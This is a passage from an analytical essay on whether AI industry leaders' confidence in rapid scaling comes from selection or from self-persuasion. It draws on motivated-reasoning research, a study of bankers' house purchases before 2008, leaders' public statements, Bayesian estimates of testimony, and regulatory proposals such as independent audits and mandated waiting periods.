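Suppose the project will do harm if it continues. If everyone else accepts the warning and stops, an employee who accepts it has little to dread. But if everyone else carries on, the employee will suffer the harm whether or not they accept the warning. Accepting it then means dreading a loss that one person can't prevent, so believing that all will be well becomes more tempting. The employee carries on too, which makes the truth harder for the next person to face. Bénabou shows that denial spreads this way when it harms others, and is self-limiting when it benefits them.

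In Bénabou's model, beliefs also tend to spread from leaders to staff, because a leader's decisions affect the staff more than the staff's decisions affect the leader. So a company can come to share its chief executive's view of AI even if it hired people with many different views. Sorting would produce the same agreement. Researchers could distinguish the two by studying employees who stayed through a change of leader or moved to a rival company. These employees should keep their opinions if sorting explains the agreement, whereas many should adopt the new leader's if Bénabou's model does.

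Applied to AI, the model implies that people who believe others will build it regardless have the strongest motive to think it is safe. That would include people who make the usual strategic argument for scaling. But this is only a prediction. Bénabou relied on case studies of disasters, such as the loss of two space shuttles, and wrote that nobody had yet formally studied motivated reasoning across a whole firm or market.

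### What bankers did with their own houses

The 2008 financial crisis provides rare evidence of what people in an industry privately believed. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested many critics' assumption that the bankers who packaged mortgages into securities knew house prices would crash and sold the securities anyway. They used public records to track the bankers' own house purchases, following 400 mid-level managers in the securitization business, along with 400 stock analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers outside property law.

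A manager who saw the crash coming should have sold property, or at least avoided buying more. The securitization managers did neither, and in 2005, close to the peak, they bought second homes or moved to more expensive ones at a rate of 12.1 purchases per 100 homeowners, compared with 7.0 for the analysts and 8.2 for the lawyers. Managers who sold the securities, whom critics most suspected of foreseeing the crash, did worse with their own houses than managers who bought the securities.

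Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* (2013) called the premise of the study "somewhat flimsy". People buy houses to live in and to show off, and according to the headline, pessimists bought them too. Cheng and his colleagues had tried to allow for this by focusing on second homes and upgrades, which people can more easily put off. They also found that the managers had not bought more cautiously relative to their incomes. The purchases are good evidence that most of these managers did not expect a general crash, but weaker evidence of what they thought about the riskiest mortgages, which the managers didn't take out themselves.

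The study therefore suggests that the managers were sincere, but, as Cheng and colleagues say, it can't show why they were unaware of the housing bubble. They may have gone into securitization because they already believed in housing, or they may have come to believe in it through their work. Both groups had also watched prices rise for years.

In 2000 and 2001, the securitization managers bought second or better homes slightly less often than the analysts, averaging 5.9 purchases a year per 100 homeowners against the analysts' 7.1. From 2004 to 2006, the managers averaged 9.7 and the analysts 7.2. Because the economists traced named individuals back in time, the managers' increase is mostly a change in what the same people did. Their beliefs may have changed, but their incomes had also grown faster than the analysts', and someone who had always trusted house prices might buy only once a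 bonus arrived.

The sample also leaves out anyone who had grown worried and left the business before early 2006, because Cheng and his colleagues took the managers' names from the attendance list of an industry conference held then. The study therefore can't measure how much those departures shaped the industry's outlook.

### What AI leaders said, and when

Nobody has recorded AI leaders' private beliefs over the years, but several of them have left a trail of public statements.

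Sam Altman was warning that AI could end the world in the months before OpenAI began in December 2015, so he held this view before he had a stake in the industry, and it did not stop him from founding the company. But these early warnings may not have gone against his interests. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that an able executive who talked of catastrophe at the time could attract attention and tens of millions of dollars from worried funders.

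His statements about regulation changed later. In May 2023 he asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most powerful models, and two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. The second position suited both his company, which was releasing models quickly, and a new administration that disliked regulation, so he may have changed his mind or only what he said publicly.

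Elon Musk's case looks more like a change of mind, because he described one. After years of warning about AI, he signed an open letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and within months he announced his own AI company, xAI. In June 2025 he said he had been dragging his feet until he realised that AI was coming with or without him. He thought it would most likely turn out well, and said that if it didn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it.

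Selection can't explain that, since he was the same person throughout. But he might have learned from events. By 2023 ChatGPT had shown that AI sold well and that several companies were racing to build it, so it had become much more reasonable to believe that others would go ahead anyway. That didn't necessarily make it wise to join them, and his money and his grudge against OpenAI would have given him the most reason to persuade himself that it was.

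Dario Amodei had worked on AI's risks for years before Anthropic existed, and he still considers them high. His company's strategy has changed more than his view of the risks. The investor Dustin Moskovitz concluded from early conversations that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier, though some employees have since said that this was never a commitment. In March 2024 Anthropic released a model that it presented as the best available, and it has competed for the lead ever since. If Moskovitz understood him correctly, Amodei changed his strategy around the time it became possible for Anthropic to take the lead.

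The memo about Gulf money shows more closely how Amodei reasons under pressure. In an October 2024 essay, he had argued that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. When the memo leaked in July 2025, Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, called it an ethical reversal. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes his explanation that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and that without it Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier".

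Amodei wrote that the money would enrich dictators, called this a real downside, and warned that the hope of further investment could give such investors influence over the company. If he had talked himself into a new view, he would probably have concluded that the money did no harm. He changed his conduct without changing his stated moral view, which is a conscious response to an incentive. The decision rested on the premise that Anthropic must stay at the frontier, which he did not reexamine in the passages that became public.

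He has also held a position that cost him business. The Information reports that, in a dispute over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would cut the company off from military work. A leader whose beliefs followed revenue would have given way. But the stance may have helped with recruitment, since many OpenAI employees had signed letters supporting it. It also concerned how customers use AI rather than how fast companies build it.

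That episode also shows that a leaked private message can be a poor guide to what its author thinks, even if it is less guarded than a speech. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei apologised for the tone of a memo to staff about OpenAI, written during the dispute, and said it did not reflect his "careful or considered views".

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research laid much of the foundation for modern AI, changed his mind in the opposite direction. He resigned from Google in 2023, after a decade there, so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer thought so. Self-persuasion would not have led a Google employee to these views, so the natural explanation is that he learned from evidence. At 75, he could also leave more easily than a younger colleague could.

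Someone comparing Google's senior researchers in 2022 and 2024 would have recorded his departure as turnover, although he left because he had changed his mind. His public statements would have suggested that he changed it when he resigned, but he had done so while still at Google.

In most of these cases, the leader came to believe early on that AI is dangerous and kept believing it. Their views changed more on strategy, including whether to join the race, whether to lead it and whose money to take. Strategic beliefs depend on what rivals are doing, and the rivals did speed up, so much of the change could be sensible learning. But strategic beliefs are also easy to distort, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the company had held back.

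### When the filters favour people who persuade themselves

Selection and self-persuasion may work together, as Yudkowsky and Soares suspect they did at AI companies. If so, selection depends less on what people believe when they arrive than on how readily their beliefs adapt.

The accounting described earlier would miss this. Suppose ten leaders all begin with a score of 4. Five are easy to persuade and move to 7 once they own shares in the company. The other five stay at 4, and three of them find the work uncomfortable and leave. Their replacements also start at 4, but the company keeps only people who settle in, and these move to 7 as well. The average rises from 4 to 6.4. Under the Price equation, all 2.4 points count as conversion, because nobody arrived with a higher score than the person they replaced. Yet if the three who left had stayed, the average would have reached only 5.5, so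 the filter was responsible for the other 0.9 points.

This can happen only if some people are consistently easier to persuade than others, and there is little evidence on whether they are. Stark and Milyavsky described their experiment with 468 students at twelve American law schools as the first to test whether some people are more prone than others to the biases that come with representing a client.

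Research on chief executives offers some indirect support. *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sørensen and Zakolyukina, 2021) uses long interviews in which consultants assessed candidates for senior jobs, and follows 67 candidates who went on to run public companies. Nine of them later held valuable share options until they expired, the usual sign of overconfidence. In their interviews, mostly before they got the top job, those nine had scored lower than the others on listening and on openness to criticism. Someone who doesn't take in criticism will find it easier to go on believing in a plan. But nine people is a very small group, and the nine also scored lower on general ability.

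Once such people are in charge, they may choose others like themselves. Guenzel and Malmendier cite an estimate that overconfident chief executives are seven times as likely as others to appoint an overconfident finance chief. Ordinary performance reviews would not necessarily remove them either, since the overconfident shop managers in Huffman's study performed no worse than the others.

A reasonable objection to the mixed case is that founding a company most experts consider foolish takes stubbornness, and a stubborn person's views should be stable. Several AI founders have held the same opinion about the danger for a decade, even as their fortunes changed enormously. The filters might select people who are stubborn about the goal but flexible about their reasons for pursuing it. That would fit the pattern in the leaders' statements, but a handful of famous people is too small a sample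 to establish it.

### Data that would settle the proportions

The most useful data would come from confidential surveys that ask people the same questions before they apply to an AI company, after they join, and after they leave. The surveys would also need to include applicants who turned down an offer and similar people who never applied. Researchers could then separate the effect of people joining and leaving from the effect of people changing their minds, and changes among the outsiders would show how many of those changes of mind came from public evidence.

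Separating the effect of the job from the choice to take it requires chance. The United States has used lotteries to allocate visas for skilled workers, so when two people accept the same job at an AI company, luck may decide which one gets to start. If scores vary by about 2 points from person to person, roughly 65 lottery winners and 65 losers would be enough to detect a one-point effect with reasonable confidence. Some of the losers would work for the company from abroad, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

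Researchers could also study how pay affects opinions. Employees receive their shares on fixed schedules and can sell them only at certain times, so researchers could check whether employees' opinions about scaling shift as their holdings grow or after they sell. To identify people who persuade themselves easily, researchers could repeat the courtroom experiment with job applicants, randomly assigning them sides in several unrelated disputes, and then check whether those who most favour their assigned side are more likely to be promoted.

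None of this would work for the dozen or so people who run frontier companies, because there are too few of them and they already have their jobs. For them the best evidence will be private documents written at the time, such as old emails, funding proposals and the records that courts release in lawsuits between founders. These can show whether a leader doubted the case for scaling before there was money to be made from it.

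## What selection implies about trust and reform

Even if selection fully explains why AI leaders believe in rapid scaling, the leaders could still be right. Treating the way a belief arose or spread as proof that it is false is the genetic fallacy. In *What are your incentives and conflicts of interest, as authors?*, Soares and Yudkowsky reject this reasoning, although it would help their case against AI companies. They write that if the most biased person in the world says it is raining, that doesn't make it sunny. They add that someone who looks only at motives can dismiss anybody, since companies want publicity and charities want donations. That person's conclusions will then depend on whom they chose to dismiss.

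Soares and Yudkowsky want people to judge the arguments about AI for themselves, but most people can't judge technical arguments and have to rely on someone's word, so they need to know how reliable it is. A bathroom scale stuck at 70 kilograms may happen to show someone's correct weight, but its reading is no evidence of what that person weighs. Similarly, when leaders are selected for believing in rapid scaling, their agreement about it can be weak evidence that they are right.

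### How much the leaders' word is worth

Suppose an outsider thinks the risk from rapid scaling is equally likely to be manageable or unmanageable. Suppose also that leaders who have passed the industry's filters would call it manageable 95 percent of the time if it is, and 90 percent of the time if it is not. When a leader says the risk is manageable, the outsider should multiply the starting odds of 1 to 1 by 95/90. That gives odds of about 1.06 to 1, or a probability of about 51 percent, barely above the original 50 percent.

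A panel of experts whom nobody chose for their views would be more informative. Suppose the panel would call the risk manageable 80 percent of the time if it is manageable and 30 percent of the time if it is not. If the panel called the risk manageable, the probability that it is manageable would rise to about 73 percent. The panel is wrong more often than the leaders when the risk is manageable, but its judgment is better evidence because the panel would usually say so if the risk were unmanageable.

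How much weight the leaders' word loses depends on how strict the filters are. In the next table, potential leaders start with the same rates as the panel, but those who think the risk manageable are more likely to reach the top:

| Chance of reaching the top for those who think the risk manageable | Leaders who call it manageable if it is | Leaders who call it manageable if it is not | Probability after one leader calls it manageable |
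|---|---|---|---|
| Same as for the others | 80% | 30% | 73% |
| 4 times as high | 94% | 63% | 60% |
| 20 times as high | 99% | 90% | 52% |

Nobody knows which row best describes frontier AI companies. The LEAP surveys found little difference between industry panellists and other experts on the pace of progress, so selection may not make the views of ordinary staff much less reliable as evidence, but the surveys did not cover danger.

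Asking more leaders helps less than one might expect. With the original rates of 95 and 90 percent, ten leaders who formed their views independently would raise the probability to 63 percent. But leaders who read the same research and answer to the same investors are not independent, so the tenth leader's opinion adds very little to the first's.

A leader who called the risk unmanageable would be more informative. At the same rates, leaders would say this 5 percent of the time if the risk were manageable and 10 percent if it weren't, so hearing it should lower the probability that the risk is manageable from 50 to 33 percent. Most warnings from AI leaders don't go that far. Amodei's, for example, come with an assurance that careful companies can make the danger very small.

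Evidence that outsiders can check is equally strong whoever supplies it. ABC News reports that Anthropic let METR review its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. People who distrust Anthropic's leaders can still use that estimate, because it came from METR's researchers. They should be more careful with results that a company selects for publication, because ten honestly reported test results mean much less if the company ran forty tests and published the ten it liked.

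### Filters among the critics

Critics of AI companies are subject to selection too. The forecaster Nuño Sempere, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10 percent, has argued that selection helps explain why some people put it at 80 percent or more. A small and able community has spent years developing arguments that AI will end in disaster, but no similar community has spent as long looking for arguments against. People who find the idea absurd usually move on to other things. Those who do object face opponents who have spent years preparing replies, and they lose arguments they might have won with equal preparation. A member of Sempere's forecasting group compared this to Christian theology, which has far more full-time defenders than full-time opponents.

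Surveys can have the same problem. A comment on *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* points out that most specialists in the philosophy of religion believe in God, but this doesn't mean most philosophers do. Similarly, people who think AI is harmless are unlikely to make a career of studying its risks, so agreement among specialists is weak evidence that the risks are high.

Rob Bensinger works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also employs Soares and Yudkowsky. He replied to Sempere that MIRI's incentives had originally favoured optimism. MIRI began as a project to build advanced AI as quickly as possible, and Yudkowsky only later came to think this was dangerous. Its first large donor, the investor Peter Thiel, stopped supporting it within a few years because he found it too gloomy. Bensinger also thinks that machine-learning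 researchers, a much larger group than MIRI's circle, have financial and social reasons to play the danger down. Both sides have been arguing for decades, so in his view selection means only that a reader needs to spend a little more time looking for the best counter-arguments.

MIRI's history is good evidence that its founders didn't become pessimists for money. But there is selection among critics too. Thiel, a donor, disagreed with MIRI and left, and it now relies on donations from people who think its concerns are important. Soares and Yudkowsky say they would love to be wrong and don't expect to make money from their book. They may well be sincere, but AI leaders may be sincere too.

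Critics probably face less strict filters, because they can publish an unpopular view of AI risk, as Sempere did, without first persuading an investor. But suppose their filters were just as strict, so that they called the risk unmanageable 95 percent of the time when it was and 90 percent of the time when it was not. If a leader and a critic then contradicted each other, the outsider would be back at exactly 50 percent. To learn anything from their debate, the outsider would have to follow the arguments or find qualified people whose careers don't depend on the answer.

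### Why replacing one leader changes little

Replacing AI leaders may do little to slow scaling, because their successors would come from the same pool of candidates and need the support of the same staff and investors. OpenAI's directors removed Altman but couldn't keep him out for even a week. Persuading a current leader to slow down would also change little in the industry if Stuart Russell is right that investors would then remove that leader.

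Reform will therefore last longer if it changes the filters that select leaders. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an attempt to change who controls appointments. Under the plan announced in 2023, trustees with no financial stake in the company would choose a growing share of its directors and eventually a majority. Because the board appoints the chief executive, the trustees could in principle support a cautious leader whom shareholders would reject. But the original design let a large enough majority of shareholders change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The trustees also can't supply computing power or make employees stay. And they are selected too, since Anthropic chose the first trustees and the trustees choose their successors.

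Investors could change what they reward by writing contracts that release money when a company passes an outside safety test, or that guarantee funding during a pause, instead of tying control to earnings as loan covenants do. An investor who insists on such terms may lose the deal to one who doesn't. Investors with stakes in several rivals have more freedom to insist, because if one company slows down, its customers may go to another company in which those investors hold a stake.

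Job candidates can reward caution too, by choosing companies for their responsible practices, as in Amodei's race to the top. Mowshowitz worries that some candidates praise a practice only to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits care about. The practice could spread anyway, so companies might behave better even if some candidates were insincere.

### What the law can change

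A law can bind every company at once, which makes it easier for a cautious company to keep up. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace at the frontier generally.

The speed limit would require every company to wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. He also said that Anthropic's own wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

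Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop. After reading the second essay, he decided he should have written 85 instead of 50.

Häggström supposes that once AI begins to improve itself rapidly, six more generations of models might pass before it reaches a critical level. A 14-day wait for each generation would total 84 days, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would total 360 to 540. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using older models during each wait. But a company that waited 60 to 90 days each time while its rivals did not could still fall many months behind, probably enough to lose its place at the frontier. If every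 company had to wait, none would fall behind by waiting, and a chief executive who favoured waiting would be more likely to keep the job.

This may be why Amodei asks for the law to require a much longer wait than he has imposed on his own company. A serious leader who feared losing to rivals would do the same, though critics may suspect that Amodei isn't serious.

The law can also make companies pay for harm. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that AI companies should be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed every safety rule. Both men think liability isn't enough on its own. It would do least to prevent a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

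Testing would give outsiders evidence that doesn't depend on a leader's word. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, which must pass safety tests before carrying passengers. Independent testers would examine the most powerful models for their ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, the risk that people lose control of them, and their ability to automate research that makes those dangers worse. The government could block a model that failed.

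Illinois took a smaller step with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require such audits. The audits alone won't slow developers down, but they could expose a leader whose assurances don't match the company's conduct.

But auditors can be subject to selection too. If companies choose and pay their own auditors, strict ones will lose business to lenient ones, even if every auditor is honest. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities and could switch agencies. Under Amodei's proposal, a government agency would do the testing, or the government would authorise and inspect private testers. Private testers would still need protection from losing business to more lenient competitors.

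### When rules protect the companies that already exist

Critics of AI regulation object that it may protect the companies already at the frontier. If complying with a law costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 20 percent for a newcomer that earns $100 million. Amodei acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic's support for regulation has drawn accusations of regulatory capture, or bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to control.

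A law can spare small companies by applying only above a certain size. Amodei's testing rules, for example, would cover only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. But a newcomer would still face the full cost of complying just as it became a serious competitor. If that kept new companies out, the rules could preserve the beliefs of today's leaders by protecting those leaders from both more cautious and more reckless founders. But having fewer competitors might also reduce the pressure to race.

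A rule that benefits Anthropic might also be good for everyone else, and rejecting it because of who proposed it would be another genetic fallacy. But Anthropic's support is weak evidence for the rule, so legislators should ask people with no stake in the company to check it.

Rules can also fail because regulators know too little. Amodei writes that a detailed law in 2023 or 2024 might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the most important dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required companies to disclose their safety procedures, and asked for binding tests only once it thought the dangers were clear. But waiting for clearer evidence also gives companies time to grow richer, which helps them resist regulation.

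### If leaders have persuaded themselves

Some of these remedies would work differently if self-persuasion, rather than selection, were the main reason for leaders' beliefs:

| Remedy | If filters are the main cause | If self-persuasion is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the chief executive | Little effect, because the successor has to pass the same filters | Little lasting effect, because the job will persuade the successor too |
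| Ask leaders to list the weaknesses in their own case | Little effect on who gets the job | May help, as it did when students negotiated over a road accident |
| Let people without shares appoint the directors | Can change who leads the company | Helps less, unless those people also make the main safety decisions |
| Make every company wait | Lets cautious leaders keep their jobs | Makes it less costly for leaders to admit that a danger is real |

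Laws that bind every company could help in either case, so legislators don't need to settle the cause before acting. Companies have more reason to care about the cause. If self-persuasion is the main problem, then before a new model is ready and there is money to lose, they could decide what evidence would make them stop. Amodei's promise to stop if safe AI looked impossible would be stronger if Anthropic named specific test results that would trigger a stop and let outside evaluators judge whether they had occurred.

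The reason leaders believe in rapid scaling also affects which of their statements deserve the most trust. If they persuaded themselves after gaining a stake in an AI company, what they said before then is a better guide than what they say now. If selection is the main cause, their early statements are no better, because the beliefs they expressed may have helped them get the job.

### Whether selection excuses anyone

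An AI leader is responsible for what they do in the job, even if someone with the same views would have taken it had they refused. Similarly, a getaway driver whom the gang could easily have replaced is still responsible for driving. Whether a leader is replaceable matters more for predicting what would happen if they resigned.

Sincerity is only a partial excuse. People usually blame someone less for an honest mistake than for deliberate harm, but they also ask whether the person took reasonable care to avoid it. A leader who knows that investors and boards favour believers in rapid scaling has reason to distrust their own confidence in it. They could ask capable people who turned down jobs at the company for their reasons, or pay someone to make the best possible case against its plans. A leader who has seriously tried to find out whether they are wrong has a better excuse than one who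 hasn't.

Two founders may have the same beliefs and be equally willing to risk other people's lives, but only one is lucky enough to find an investor and get the chance. Philosophers call this moral luck, and they disagree about whether the funded founder deserves more blame. But she has more power to cause harm, and so a greater duty to be careful.

Investors and directors are also partly responsible for what sort of person runs an AI company, even if they never discuss the dangers of AI. An investor who turns down a cautious founder because a faster company looks more profitable is making an ordinary business decision. But if most investors do the same, they share responsibility for an industry in which cautious founders can't compete.
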